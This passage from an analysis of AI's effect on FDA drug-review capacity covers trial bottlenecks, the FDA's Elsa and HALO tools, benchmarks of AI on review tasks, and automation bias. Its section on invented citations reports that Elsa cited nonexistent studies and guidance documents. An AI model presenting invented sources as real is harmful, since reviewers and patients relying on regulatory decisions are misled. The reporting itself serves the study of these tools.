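| Drugs per year | Now | Tripled, historical rates | Tripled, better Phase 1 rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enter Phase 1 | 670 | 2,010 | 2,010 |
| Enter Phase 2 | 348 | 1,045 | 1,521 |
| Enter Phase 3 | 101 | 302 | 440 |
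| Reach a marketing application | 58 | 175 | 254 |
| Win approval | 53 | 158 | 230 |

The FDA would therefore receive 116 more applications a year at the historical rates, 196 more at the better Phase 1 rate, and about 168 more at IQVIA's Phase 1 rate of 75%. If the additional drugs passed Phase 1 at the better rate and Phase 2 40% of the time, the increase would be about 270.

The same review reports a median of 8.3 years in clinical development, so if Phase 1 entries tripled in 2027, marketing applications would not reach the new level until around 2035. Applications for some cancer drugs would arrive several years sooner.

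Assuming each application takes the FDA's average staff hours for a novel product, 116 more applications would require about 440 full-time staff, and 196 more would require about 740. If the FDA grew as quickly as it did in 2023 and 2024, it could add 740 staff in a little over two years. The FDA would have failed to plan for these applications if it still lacked the capacity to review them after eight years' warning.

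The FDA would get much less warning of the earlier work. As many as 1,340 additional INDs a year could arrive as soon as the trials were ready to start, along with requests for meetings. The number would be lower if companies ran their first trials abroad.

The AI-originated drugs already in trials are a much smaller group. These 117 products would produce about 22 marketing applications in total, spread over roughly a decade. This estimate assumes that all 60 products that have finished Phase 1 passed it, and that the eight of those that have also finished Phase 2 passed that too. It also assumes that the other 57 pass Phase 1 at the 87.5% rate and that later phases go as they usually do. A large increase in applications would have to come from drugs not yet in trials.

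### Trials as the slow step

In the tripling example, 200 to 340 more drugs would enter Phase 3 every year. If each needed 1,000 patients and $100 million, companies would have to recruit another 200,000 to 340,000 people and find another $20 billion to $34 billion a year. For comparison, IntuitionLabs quotes an estimate that investors have put about $60 billion into AI drug discovery since 2019. Many companies would probably hold promising drugs after Phase 2 until they had enough money and patients to continue, so those drugs would be delayed before any regulator saw an application.

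Roland reports that total development time in 2025 matched the longest of the past decade because trials took longer, partly due to slow enrolment, and companies left longer gaps between them.

In her reply to Amodei in Asimov Press, Ruxandra Teslo uses osteoporosis to argue that better drug candidates won't solve the problem of slow, expensive trials. Scientists have an unusually good animal model for the disease, rats whose ovaries have been removed, and 83.7% of Phase 3 osteoporosis trials succeed, compared with 57.8% for all diseases. Yet only two candidates are in late-stage development, which suggests that lack of confidence in the drugs isn't the main obstacle to investment. Fractures are infrequent, so a trial typically needs 10,000 to 16,000 people, follows them for three to five years, and costs between $500 million and $1 billion.

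Teslo also cites a 2015 study of cancer research, which found that blood cancers attracted 112% more private investment than solid tumours. Companies can usually win approval for blood cancer drugs by showing an early sign of benefit, but they often can't for solid tumours. If AI makes candidates cheap but trials stay slow, money will go to diseases where trials give quick results. About half of the studies that Jayatunga and colleagues examined were already in cancer. Any queue would then form first in the FDA's cancer divisions, while reviewers of drugs for ageing or bone disease might see little change.

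The main counterargument is that stronger drugs need smaller trials. In a simple trial with two equal groups, a common approximation for the number of patients in each group is

n = 16 / d²

where d is the drug's effect divided by the normal variation between patients (the standard deviation). This gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the usual statistical standard. An effect of 0.2 needs 400 patients per group, and an effect of 0.4 needs only 100. The same logic applies to osteoporosis. A trial of a drug that prevents half of fractures needs to observe about 65 of them, compared with about 250 for a drug that prevents 30%. Teslo's example therefore doesn't rule out much smaller trials if AI finds much better drugs.

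But trials also need to be large enough to test safety. After 16 weeks, zasocitinib had completely cleared the skin of 35% of patients, compared with 14% on Sotyktu, an existing drug. By a standard calculation, a trial of about 125 patients would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that large, yet Takeda's results cover nearly 3,000. A drug that people may take for decades needs a large safety record. If 300 people take a drug and none has a particular side effect, the true rate could still be as high as one in 100. Even for a highly effective drug, ruling out a rate of one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 people.

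Stronger drugs also don't make slow diseases progress faster. Even if a drug cleared patients' skin completely by week 16, doctors would need to treat them for a year to learn what happens after a year. Larger effects would reduce the cost of trials more reliably than their length.

### Getting into trials sooner

In June 2026 the US health department, HHS, launched a programme to speed up the early stages of testing. HHS's *Operation TrialBlazer* (2026) reports that companies that ask the FDA for advice before filing an IND file it an average of 380 days after asking. After the 30-day IND review, approval by an ethics board and contract negotiations with hospitals can take up to 13 more months. In Australia, a trial can begin less than 70 days after the company submits its final plan.

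A shortage of reviewers accounts for little of this. Companies may wait up to 60 days for the advice meeting, but they spend most of the 380 days on laboratory work and paperwork, some of it unnecessary. According to HHS, some companies submit more than six months of data on a drug's stability when they need only enough to cover the planned trial. The FDA thinks clearer, lighter requirements could save six to twelve months. *HHS and Congress Push to Streamline and Onshore Clinical Trials* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Cooley, argues that AI could not make the FDA's existing framework efficient enough to close the gap with other countries.

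The programme includes one experiment with review capacity. Karim Mikhail, who heads FDA's biologics centre, writes in the agency's *America Must Address Early Clinical Development* (2026) that the process before an IND cannot meet demand "at scale", especially for cell and gene therapies. Under a pilot that FDA (2026) opened in September, universities and other outside institutions help companies prepare their INDs, and FDA reviewers read each part as it is ready. If the outside institutions catch most mistakes, FDA staff will have fewer to find. But reviewers could also have to read more drafts, and a faster route would attract more companies. FDA accepted applications to the pilot until October 30, so there are no results yet.

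Teslo proposes a more radical change, modelled on Australia. Ethics committees there approve most early trials, and the company only notifies the regulator. If the United States did the same for most conventional drugs, many INDs would no longer need a full FDA review. American ethics boards would take over the work and would have to hire toxicologists and other specialists. Teslo reports that Australian sites start about twice as fast as American ones, but the estimate comes from informal interviews with industry leaders.

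### Changing what companies must prove

Amodei's proposals for replacing some experiments with AI include simulated dosing, predicted toxicity, synthetic control groups and new surrogate endpoints. Wendy Epstein and Sarfaraz Niazi propose a test for such changes in the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI Can Invent Drugs Faster. It Still Has to Prove They Work*. They argue that the FDA should identify the uncertainty the evidence is meant to resolve for every major requirement. The agency should accept a validated model or a smaller study if either can resolve that uncertainty, and insist on a randomised trial if only a randomised trial can.

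Simulated dosing does well on this test. A model predicts how much of a drug will be in the blood at each dose, and measurements from a few dozen volunteers quickly confirm or refute the prediction. Companies could then try fewer doses in the larger trials.

Predicted toxicity is harder to judge, because a wrong prediction can harm volunteers. The FDA already accepts tests in one animal species instead of two in some cases, such as when it knows the class of drugs well. But for a new kind of molecule, a model may have little relevant human data to learn from. Schrödinger, which designs drugs by computer, stopped developing a cancer drug in August 2025 after two patients in its Phase 1 trial died from the treatment.

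A synthetic control group uses records of past patients, or a model of them, in place of a placebo group. In a trial with two equal groups, replacing all of the controls halves the number of patients to recruit but does not shorten the follow-up. Synthetic controls work best when untreated patients reliably get worse and the drug has a dramatic effect. If the effect is modest, a small difference between past and present patients could explain all of it.

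Surrogate endpoints would save the most time. A surrogate is an early measurement used to predict a later benefit, such as bone density in place of fractures. Using one can cut years from a trial, but it can also mislead. Around 1990, a trial in heart-attack survivors tested two drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, which doctors regarded as a warning of sudden death. Patients who took the drugs died more than twice as often as those on placebo.

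Amodei considers surrogates particularly important for ageing and brain diseases. Epstein and Niazi, who are most cautious about these areas, give the example of an Alzheimer's drug whose target has not been validated in humans, and say that no algorithm's confidence could replace a trial. Experience with Alzheimer's partly supports both sides. In 2021 the FDA approved aducanumab because it removed protein deposits from the brain, although its trials gave conflicting results on whether it slowed the disease. Its maker abandoned it in 2024. A later drug, lecanemab, removed the same deposits and modestly slowed decline in a trial of about 1,800 people. A surrogate can be right, but finding out takes long trials. Teslo adds that researchers took 12 years to get bone density ready for use as a surrogate in osteoporosis trials, largely because companies held the data separately and nobody had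 much reason to pay for the work.

Epstein and Niazi's example of a trial that companies could often skip is the efficacy study for a biosimilar, a near copy of an existing biological medicine. Laboratory tests can show that the copy matches, and patients have already taken the original. Many AI-originated drugs fall between the two examples. Zasocitinib acts on the same target as Sotyktu, so reviewers already have some idea of its benefits and risks, while rentosertib acts on a new target. The same rule could reasonably let a company do less testing for zasocitinib than for rentosertib.

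The FDA is also reducing the number of trials it expects. Spencer Fane's *Operation TrialBlazer Launches to Restore U.S. Leadership to Clinical Trials* describes draft guidance on when one good trial, with other supporting evidence, is enough for approval. This may change less than it seems, since most of the new drugs approved in 2024 already relied on a single trial.

These changes might not reduce reviewers' work. Epstein and Niazi want companies to disclose a model's training data, assumptions and known failures, and to test its predictions against what happened to real patients. An FDA statistician who used to check one trial might then have to check a smaller trial and a model.

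### Ways round the queue

AI can find new uses for drugs already on sale, which doctors can prescribe through the off-label route Tabarrok described. In February 2020, researchers at BenevolentAI used the company's software to identify baricitinib, an arthritis pill, as a possible treatment for COVID-19. American doctors could already have prescribed it for that use, but few had good reason to until a trial of about 1,000 patients showed that it shortened recovery. The FDA authorised emergency use in November 2020 and gave full approval in May 2022.

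Companies have little reason to fund such a trial for a cheap old drug, and insurers may refuse to pay for an unapproved use. Doctors don't always wait for evidence. David Radley and colleagues estimated in 2006 that 21% of American prescriptions for common drugs were off-label, and that about three quarters of those had little or no scientific support. If AI suggested thousands of new uses, some patients would benefit years earlier and others would take drugs that don't help them.

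Companies can also start trials abroad. Rentosertib's Phase 2 trial took place at 22 sites in China, and a professor in Beijing leads the Phase 3 trial. Recursion, another AI drug company, got permission from Britain's regulator to begin a cancer trial in January 2025. According to HHS, China's share of Phase 1 trials overtook the United States' share in 2021, and China had 39% of all registered trials in 2024.

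This spares the FDA some early work and can get drugs to foreign patients sooner. American patients gain much less, because companies still need FDA approval to sell in the United States and the agency may want more evidence. In 2022 the FDA refused to approve sintilimab, a cancer drug that China had approved, because the main trial had enrolled only Chinese patients, and asked for another trial in a more varied population.

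### Software flaws, where a backlog did form

In computer security, AI has already produced work faster than people could deal with it. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of software flaws that its AI has found. In a critical review, the security firm VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers. About 4% of the total had a recorded fix (*Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, Infosecurity Magazine, November 2026).

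Someone who finds a software flaw can report it to the maintainer within a day at almost no cost, but a drug needs years of trials before a company can submit a marketing application and pay a fee in the millions of dollars. Most drug candidates fail or lose funding before then. Software maintainers also have no equivalent of the FDA's goal dates, and many are volunteers with no fee income.

A report of a software flaw is also usually easier to check than a drug, because a programmer can often reproduce the flaw and test the fix the same day. Better tools might therefore clear a software backlog much faster than a drug backlog.

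INDs and requests for advice resemble flaw reports more than marketing applications do, because companies can send them before any human trial and pay no fee. But an IND requires animal studies and a manufactured drug, which cost far more than a flaw report. A 510(k) for a software device is more like a flaw report than an IND is, since it often needs no new trial and the application fee is in the tens of thousands of dollars. If AI made such devices very cheap to develop, the FDA could receive many more applications within months.

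## How regulators already use AI in reviews

All FDA staff now have access to AI tools, which they use to search and summarise documents, compare labels and write code. Humans still make the decisions. Officials have described large time savings on particular tasks, but none of their figures shows that AI has shortened a whole review or let the agency review more applications.

### The FDA's tools

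The FDA finished its first pilot of generative AI with scientific reviewers in May 2025. Commissioner Marty Makary said he was "blown away" by the results (FDA, 2025). *FDA plans to roll out AI agency-wide for reviews in June* (Eglovitch, 2025) reports that one of his first actions as commissioner was to order every centre to start using the technology immediately and to be on a common system by June 30. The agency did not announce how many reviewers took part, which tasks they tried or how often the AI was wrong.

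On June 2 the FDA launched Elsa, an assistant based on a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. It grew out of an earlier tool in the drugs centre called CDER GPT, according to BioPharma Dive. Officials and lawyers who follow the agency have described these uses of Elsa and related tools:

- Elsa summarises reports of side effects, compares drug labels and writes code for databases of animal and laboratory studies, according to the FDA.
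- Reviewers of new drugs can ask for a history of a product's earlier submissions, which may span years.
- In pilots, reviewers use AI to scan thousands of pages for contradictions and for data that need an expert's attention, as HLC's *How FDA itself is using AI* describes.
- Toxicologists use AI to help judge from published papers how toxic a substance is, according to Turow (2026), in *Report From FDLI Annual Meeting*, an account of a food and drug law conference.
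- Other staff use it to choose which factories to inspect, and to find low-risk ones that may need only a one-day visit.

In a June 2025 article, Makary and Vinay Prasad, who then ran the biologics centre, said the FDA would use AI for a first-pass review of the documents it receives (Craven, 2025, *Makary, Prasad lay out priorities for FDA*). HLC advises companies to expect reviewers to use AI to query their meeting packages instead of reading them from front to back. That would save time, but reviewers could miss problems they didn't think to ask about.

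In December 2025 the FDA gave staff "agentic" tools, which can plan and carry out several steps of a task. FDA (2025) lists conducting premarket reviews, checking completed reviews and managing meetings among the intended uses. Use is voluntary. The agency also held a two-month contest in which employees built their own agents.

Until 2026, FDA staff had to find documents and upload them to Elsa for each conversation. In May the FDA released Elsa 4.0, which can also analyse numerical data and draw charts, and announced that it had merged more than 40 data systems into a platform called HALO. The agency has begun connecting the two so that staff can search its records through Elsa. For reviewers who spend much of their time looking for documents, this could help more than a better language model would.

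(In November 2026 the agency's website was using "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", as FDA (2026) explains, because of an executive order. The tools are the same.)

### How many staff use them

By December 2025 more than 70% of FDA staff were using Elsa, according to the agency's internal data. In April 2026 health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. told a House committee that more than 90% of FDA reviewers were using AI tools to speed up drug approvals, according to Hogan Lovells' *FDA AI tool Elsa 4.0 and HALO unveiled* (2026). These figures don't show that use grew, because the first covers all staff but only one tool, while the second covers only reviewers but any AI tool. Neither figure measures how often people use AI or what they use it for.

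A count of AI projects is even less informative. Fierce Healthcare's *AI use is surging across HHS, jumping 148% at the FDA* summarises a Bipartisan Policy Center study of the health department's official inventory. The FDA's entries rose by 148% between fiscal years 2024 and 2025, but some of the growth across the department may come from new reporting rules. The reported breakdown by stage is also unreliable, because the shares of projects in preparation, in pilots, in use and retired add up to 67% for the FDA and 124% for the National Institutes of Health.

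### Claimed time savings

| Claim | Who made it | Task | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three days reduced to minutes | Jinzhong Liu, a deputy office director in the drugs centre | "Scientific review tasks" | Liu's own experience |
| Two or three days reduced to six minutes | Makary | Not specified | What one reviewer told Makary |
| 85% more efficient | Tiffany Branch, an FDA manager | Answering public requests for records | Comparison with manual processing |
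| "Dramatically" less time gathering information | Officials at the May 2026 conference | Finding guidance, past decisions and submissions | Estimate that this once took about 50% of staff time |

The two claims that AI cut days of work to minutes both date from the weeks around the first pilot and may describe the same piece of work. Even if they are accurate, saving three working days, or 24 hours, would cut 0.3% of the average 7,849 staff hours the FDA spends on an application for a novel product. AI would need to save that much time on about a hundred tasks in a review to cut the work by 30%.

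Branch's figure is for requests under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public ask for government records. Eglovitch (2026) reports in *FDA officials discuss new AI tool HALO, other applications of AI* that the agency gets 12,000 of these requests a year and that the number is growing by 20% annually. "85% more efficient" could mean that each request takes 85% less time, so the same staff could handle almost seven times as many. It could also mean that the same staff can handle 85% more requests, a gain that growth in requests would use up in a little over three years. Officials also reported 98% accuracy in redacting confidential business information from the released documents. This work is useful, but much easier to check than a judgment about whether a drug is safe.

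The claim about gathering information matters most for review capacity because gathering is a large part of every review. If it does take half of a reviewer's time, making it instant with AI would let each reviewer handle at most twice as many applications. If AI removed 80% of the gathering time, output would rise by 67%, or by only 25% if the reviewer then spent half of the saved time checking the AI's answers.

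A 25% gain across the roughly 4,600 full-time posts' worth of work covered by the drug fee act would still equal about 1,150 extra people, more than the 740 needed for the additional marketing applications in the example where Phase 1 entries tripled. But it is also close to the 20% gain that Steven Grossman calculated the remaining staff would need to make up for recent departures, so at first most of it would replace lost capacity. The 50% is an estimate that officials gave at a conference, and nobody there gave a figure for how much time gathering information takes now.

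Turow reports that manufacturers are also building AI to look for problems in their own submissions before they file. If these tools find errors that would otherwise lead to a complete response letter, they would save the FDA a second review cycle. But companies may use AI to write longer applications, which would give reviewers more to read.

### Invented citations and other errors

In July 2025, three FDA employees told CNN that Elsa had cited studies that did not exist, as NBC Palm Springs (2025) reports. Employees also complained that it misdescribed real studies. One called any answer they lacked time to check "unreliable," according to Engadget's *FDA employees say the agency's Elsa generative AI hallucinates entire studies*. Many outlets repeated the story, but they relied on the same few employees.

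NOTUS's *‘They Have To Figure Out If They Can Trust The Software’* separately reports that a reviewer had stopped using Elsa to draft letters that cited FDA guidance because it invented guidance documents. One invented document was believable enough that colleagues searched for it on the agency's network. Another employee asked Elsa for a link to a legal provision they knew existed and received a broken link.

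Other staff had better results. In *FDA's Elsa AI tool gets mixed response from some staff*, a reviewer told Al-Faruque (2025) about uploading test reports, asking Elsa questions about them and comparing the reports with technical standards. The reviewer checked the answers and found only two minor mistakes. But when two senior officials asked Elsa who ran the agency, it gave the previous commissioner's name, because its information ended in April 2024.

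These experiences are compatible because a language model answering from memory may give a plausible but false answer, and is less likely to do so when the user has supplied a document containing the answer. The FDA extended this approach with retrieval-augmented generation, in which software first searches a chosen collection for relevant passages and then gives them to the model with the question. This makes invented sources less likely, but the search can still miss an important document, and the model can still misread the text it is given.

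Jeremy Walsh, then the FDA's chief AI officer, acknowledged the problem, according to The Decoder's *FDA is using an AI system that staff say frequently invents*. A health department spokesperson told NOTUS that all language models "inherently hallucinate", and that the FDA had added guardrails, disclaimers and training. Elsa displays a warning that it can make mistakes and that human experts must make all regulatory decisions. In May 2026 the agency said that its experts verify all inputs, analyses and uses of the output.

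Verifying all AI output would be a strong safeguard, but it would also limit how much time AI saves. A reviewer can check that a cited study exists in a minute, but checking that a summary of 2,000 pages leaves out nothing important could take almost as long as reading them.

The reports of invented studies come from Elsa's first two months and are a poor guide to its accuracy today. *US Food and Drug Administration Shifts to AI-Enhanced Regulatory Review* (Athni, 2026) reports that the FDA has since switched the underlying model from Anthropic's Claude to Google's Gemini. Language models have also improved a great deal. At the May 2026 conference, officials described an automated system called REN Bench that tests models' answers against the agency's own data. Turow's account includes no scores from it.

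AI may also fail to weigh studies by quality, which is a more basic limit and possibly harder to fix. Steven Musser, a senior FDA official, told the same conference that AI might report that 100 papers find a substance dangerous and three do not, without assessing which studies were better designed. Three large, careful studies can be stronger evidence than 100 weak ones, and weighing them is much of a reviewer's job. Musser was describing the agency's tools, and a stronger model might do better. AI can also give different answers to the same question, which makes decisions based on them harder to defend.

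Athni raises two longer-term worries. When reviewers all search the same platform instead of gathering evidence separately, as they once did, a retrieval error could affect several parts of a review. Reviewers who rarely read the original data may also lose the ability to notice when a summary is wrong.

### Confidential data

FDA staff are not allowed to use one company's application to review another's. A tool that searches across applications could break this rule without anyone noticing, for example by drawing on a rival's unpublished trial to answer a question about side effects. The agency says its AI tool, Elsa, does not train on data from companies. The agency also uses a technical standard, the Model Context Protocol, that lets staff trace an answer to the records it came from.

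Sridhar Mantha, then the acting chief information officer, said that HALO separates data by centre. The FDA also needs finer controls within each centre, because the same centre usually reviews competing drugs. But tight controls could stop reviewers from finding useful precedents. Similar caution made Elsa less useful in 2025. A reviewer told NOTUS that Elsa had no access to agency files, partly because the FDA did not want Anthropic's engineers to see them.

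### After the leadership changes

By July 2026 Makary, Walsh and Mantha had all left. Kyle Diamantas, then acting commissioner, said AI remained a top priority. But Tala Fakhouri, a former FDA official now at the consultancy Parexel, told BioPharma Dive it was unclear who was in charge of agency-wide AI. Fakhouri noticed that the officials speaking about AI at conferences all represented individual divisions, and thought the FDA might return to separate tools for each division. The agency has appointed a deputy commissioner for technology and AI, according to RAPS's *FDA names permanent CDER, CBER directors, new deputy commissioner for AI*, so a senior official is again responsible for the work.

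Fakhouri also wants the FDA to tell companies how its reviewers use AI, so that companies can label their data in ways that both the reviewers and the software can use.

On July 2, the health department's inspector general announced an audit of whether AI governance across the department follows federal rules on matters such as security, accountability and privacy (HHS OIG, *Audit of HHS Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). An agency could pass such an audit even if its AI tools save no time, so the results may add little to the evidence on review capacity.

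### Watching trials as they run

The FDA's most ambitious use of AI is in monitoring clinical trials. Axios' *FDA to use AI to track clinical trials in real time* reports that in April 2026 the agency announced two "proof of concept" trials in which it sees signs of safety and efficacy as they emerge. One tests an AstraZeneca drug for lymphoma, and the other an Amgen drug for small cell lung cancer. Normally, hospitals send their results to the company, which analyses them and later submits them to the FDA. Officials call this a bottleneck and want the data sooner.

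Makary said that 45% of the time between a Phase 1 trial and a marketing application is "dead time", spent on paperwork and other administration. Walsh thought it might be possible to cut total trial time by 20 to 40%. That would save one and a half to three years of the seven-and-a-half-year average that OpenAI cites. Even the low end is longer than a standard FDA review, so if Walsh is right, this project could help patients more than any tool that speeds up the review.

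It is still a forecast. The agency had confirmed that it could receive signals from AstraZeneca's trial through Paradigm Health, a trial technology company. This shows that the connection works, but not that either trial will finish sooner. Real-time data can't make tumours respond faster, and some of the gap between phases is time companies spend raising money or deciding whether to continue.

Looking at results early also raises the risk of a false positive. If researchers test a useless drug at the usual 5% significance threshold, check the results five times at even intervals and stop as soon as they look positive, they will wrongly declare success about 14% of the time. Trials already deal with this by setting stricter thresholds for early results and showing those results only to an independent committee. The FDA would have to fit its own access into those rules, particularly in trials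 where doctors and patients must not know who is getting the drug.

The project could also increase the agency's workload. At the success rates used earlier, about 12 drugs enter Phase 1 for each one that reaches a marketing application. If FDA staff followed every trial closely, they would spend time on many drugs that they would never have to review for approval. Software might do most of the monitoring, but someone would have to respond to its alerts.

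The FDA asked for comments on a broader pilot that could have begun in the summer of 2026. RAPS's *FDA asked to clarify AI pilot objectives for early-phase clinical trials* reports that companies and academics wanted clearer objectives, specific metrics and a governance structure for what appears to be the same pilot. One useful metric would be the time from the last patient's visit to the FDA's next decision, compared with the same interval in similar trials run in the ordinary way.

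### Europe, Britain and China

The EMA has its own AI initiative, Regulus, which Turow mentions. European regulators also have Scientific Explorer, a tool for searching earlier scientific advice and other regulatory documents. Under principles that the EMA and the national medicines agencies issued in September 2024, staff who use language models should protect confidential data, check outputs critically, keep learning how the tools work, and know whom to ask when something seems wrong. National agencies supply most of the experts who assess drugs for the EMA, so a tool will add much capacity only if those agencies adopt it too.

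In an April 2024 policy paper, Britain's MHRA said it was exploring whether machine learning could make an initial assessment of the documents in a licence application. It hoped to get better applications and spend fewer staff hours on them. This resembles the first-pass review that Makary and Prasad later proposed. Saving staff time would appeal to an agency that had recently lost many experienced assessors, but those losses also left it with fewer people who could recognise a bad assessment.

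In June 2024 China's regulator published a list of 15 uses for AI in drug regulation, including help with checking and reviewing applications. China may have the most to gain from small improvements. Its drug review centre almost kept up with new applications in 2025, and a 4% productivity gain would have let it keep up fully.

These documents set out plans and rules, and don't measure whether reviewers became faster or more accurate.

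### Measuring the effect on capacity

An agency can easily record how many employees use an AI tool and how long a task takes them. To find out whether AI has raised review capacity, it would have to test whether the same staff can assess more applications as well as before.

Review time is a poor measure of how much AI helps reviewers, because it mostly depends on the deadlines. A reviewer who saves a week may spend it on a closer look at the data, another application or a meeting, without changing the approval date. For the same reason, the FDA's punctuality in 2025 doesn't prove that AI made up for the lost staff.

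Staff hours per application would be a better measure, and the FDA already tracks them for its workload forecasts. If the average for a novel product fell from 7,849 hours to 6,000, the agency could review about 30% more novel products with the same staff. But hours would also fall if reviewers checked less. To tell the difference, the FDA could have a second team review a sample of applications without AI and compare what each team found. This would be faster than waiting for safety warnings and withdrawals after approval, which would take years.

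Elsa's effect is hard to estimate because the FDA gave the tool to every centre within a few weeks, leaving no comparison group. Use was voluntary, and the people who chose it may already have been faster or more comfortable with software. The agency could still test the connection between Elsa and HALO by giving some review divisions full access a few months before others, in random order. It could then compare the divisions' hours, backlogs of meeting requests and errors found in their reviews.

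## Whether AI-assisted review can be made safe

How much capacity an agency gains from AI depends on how much of its work AI speeds up and how much of the output staff have to check. If 60% of reviewers' hours go to tasks that AI can do in half the time, each application needs 70% of the old hours, and the same staff can review 1.43 times as many. Even if AI did those tasks instantly, they could review only 2.5 times as many. To keep up with a threefold rise in applications, the agency would need AI to make, for example, four fifths of the work six times faster.

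The 60% is only an illustration. Eastern Research Group's *Evaluation of FDA Resource Capacity Planning for PDUFA, BsUFA and GDUFA* (2025) has the best data on how FDA staff spend their time. The table shows the hours that the drugs centre recorded under the drug fee act in fiscal year 2024.

| Work | Hours | Share |
|---|---|---|
| INDs | 1,285,956 | 18.5% |
| Original marketing applications | 632,827 | 9.1% |
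| New uses, labels and manufacturing changes for approved drugs | 467,030 | 6.7% |
| Meetings with companies | 179,072 | 2.6% |
| Other direct review work | 96,568 | 1.4% |
| Leave, administration, training, policy, research and other work | 4,291,426 | 61.7% |

Direct review takes up only 38% of the hours, so the effect of halving that work with AI would depend on the other 62%. Some of those hours, such as leave and training, grow with the number of staff. If all of them did, capacity would double, because each reviewer would have as much time for applications as before. If they all grew with the number of applications, capacity would rise by only 24%. The true figure is probably somewhere in between. The data don't separate reading from calculation or judgment, so they can't show what share of review work AI could speed up. They do show that a good tool for INDs would affect twice as many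 hours as one for marketing applications.

Checking AI's work would use up some of the time AI saves, as in the earlier example of gathering information. How much staff need to check depends on how accurate the tools are.

### Tests on review-like tasks

Researchers have tested language models on several of the tasks involved in reviewing a drug application, but no published test seems to cover a complete application. Most of these tests used models that companies have since replaced with stronger ones, so today's models would probably do better.

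One such task is copying results out of trial reports. Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model*, compared AI extraction checked by a person with extraction done entirely by people, during six real reviews of medical evidence. *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* tests a more automated system, otto-SR, against graduate-level researchers. Another task is working out which drug caused a side effect. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-referenced evaluation of large language models for primary suspect drug identification*, gave models and pharmacy students reports from the FDA's side-effect database and compared their answers with those of experts.

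| Task | Sample | AI | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extract trial data, with a person checking the AI | 9,341 items | 91.0% correct | 89.0% correct |
| Extract trial data, AI alone | 4,495 items | 93.1% correct | 79.7% correct |
| Find the relevant studies | 32,357 citations | 96.7% found | 81.7% found |
| Name the drug most likely to blame | 45 reports | 87–92% correct | 87% correct |

In these tests AI did at least as well as the people. In the study by Gartlehner and colleagues, major errors were about equally common with and without AI (2.5% and 2.7%), and AI saved a median of 41 minutes per study. The saving would be useful but small, at about 34 hours for an application with 50 studies, or 0.4% of the average staff time for a novel product.

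AI extracts data less accurately from harder material. *Human versus artificial intelligence for data extraction in systematic literature reviews*, a 2026 conference abstract, reports accuracy of 37 to 67% on regulatory and clinical trial extraction tasks. Helms Andersen, Marcussen and colleagues found in *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools as Second Reviewers for Data Extraction* that two AI tools invented 4% of the data they extracted.

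Naming a suspect drug was also fairly easy, because more than half of the reports had several acceptable answers. In *Large Language Models for World Health Organization–Uppsala Monitoring Centre Drug–Adverse Event Causality*, Ha, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked models how likely each drug was to have caused the reaction. The best configuration agreed with the experts on 80% of 337 judgments. But the experts had rated 61% of the drug–reaction pairs "unlikely", so always answering "unlikely" would have scored 61%, and the weakest configuration scored 58%. Even the best configuration did poorly on the "possible" cases, where the evidence is mixed and a reviewer most needs help.

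### Finding what is wrong

A reviewer also has to notice errors that nobody has pointed out. Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers for *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*. The best AI system caught 71 and the worst 30, and all of them together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were all omissions, such as a deleted statement that the researchers had reported all their measures. The best system made 512 comments on the ten papers, and Litvak didn't check how many were right.

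Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, did measure false alarms. They planted 357 errors in 30 papers from astrophysics and machine learning. The best system caught 71% of the errors in astrophysics and 81% in machine learning. For most systems, fewer than 10% of the objections to the copies without planted errors were wrong. An older checker did worse on both counts. It caught 60% of 90 planted mistakes, and people confirmed 83% of the problems it flagged in published papers (*To Err Is Human*, 2025).

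Human reviewers miss a great deal too. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a trial in which 221 reviewers for a medical journal found an average of two out of eight planted weaknesses. In another, 522 reviewers found an average of 2.6 out of nine major errors. AI may therefore already be better than a typical journal reviewer at finding errors, although the models and these reviewers were tested on different papers. FDA reviewers are harder to beat, because they work in teams for months, can analyse the raw patient data and question the company.

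People and AI also tend to find different problems. *Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review* (2026) compares AI and human reviews of 72 student data-analysis projects. AI caught technical mistakes that people overlooked, while people were better at judging what the results meant. This is a good argument for adding AI to a full human review, which could make reviews safer but would not make them quicker.

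### Questions about FDA documents

*FDARxBench* (Xiong, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a joint project with the FDA's generic-drug reviewers, is the test closest to the agency's own work. Its 17,223 questions, most of them written with AI help, cover 700 drug labels. Given the whole label, the best model answered 56% of the simple factual questions correctly, and the best score on questions that combined two sections was 47%. When researchers gave the models the right passage, accuracy rose to about 80%, so the main difficulty was finding the passage. Models also did worse on longer labels, and an average label is only a few thousand words, a tiny fraction of the length of an application.

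These scores probably understate what the models can do. A small, weak model got 50% of the factual questions right, only six points below the best one, which is suspiciously close. Xiong and colleagues warn that their grading may mark an answer wrong for being more complete than the reference answer. They also didn't test people, so nobody knows how an FDA reviewer would score.

### Automation bias

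The FDA relies on its staff to catch AI's mistakes, but people tend to accept a machine's output even when they should notice an error. This is called automation bias.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken 20 hours of training in using AI critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six invented patients and could choose to consult suggestions from ChatGPT. About 70% did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors into the suggestions for three of the patients. These doctors scored 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for the others, a gap of 14 points after adjustment. If the whole loss came from the three flawed cases, it was about 28 points on each.

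The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice is worse than none, but an earlier experiment can. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues reported in *JAMA* in 2023 that 457 clinicians diagnosed 73% of cases correctly on their own. An ordinary AI model raised this by about three percentage points, and a deliberately biased one lowered it by 11. Showing clinicians an explanation of the biased model's output did little to help. Experience only partly protects against wrong advice. In a study of 27 radiologists that Thomas Dratsch and colleagues published the same year, the most experienced group was right 82% of the time when the AI's suggestion was correct and 46% when it was wrong.

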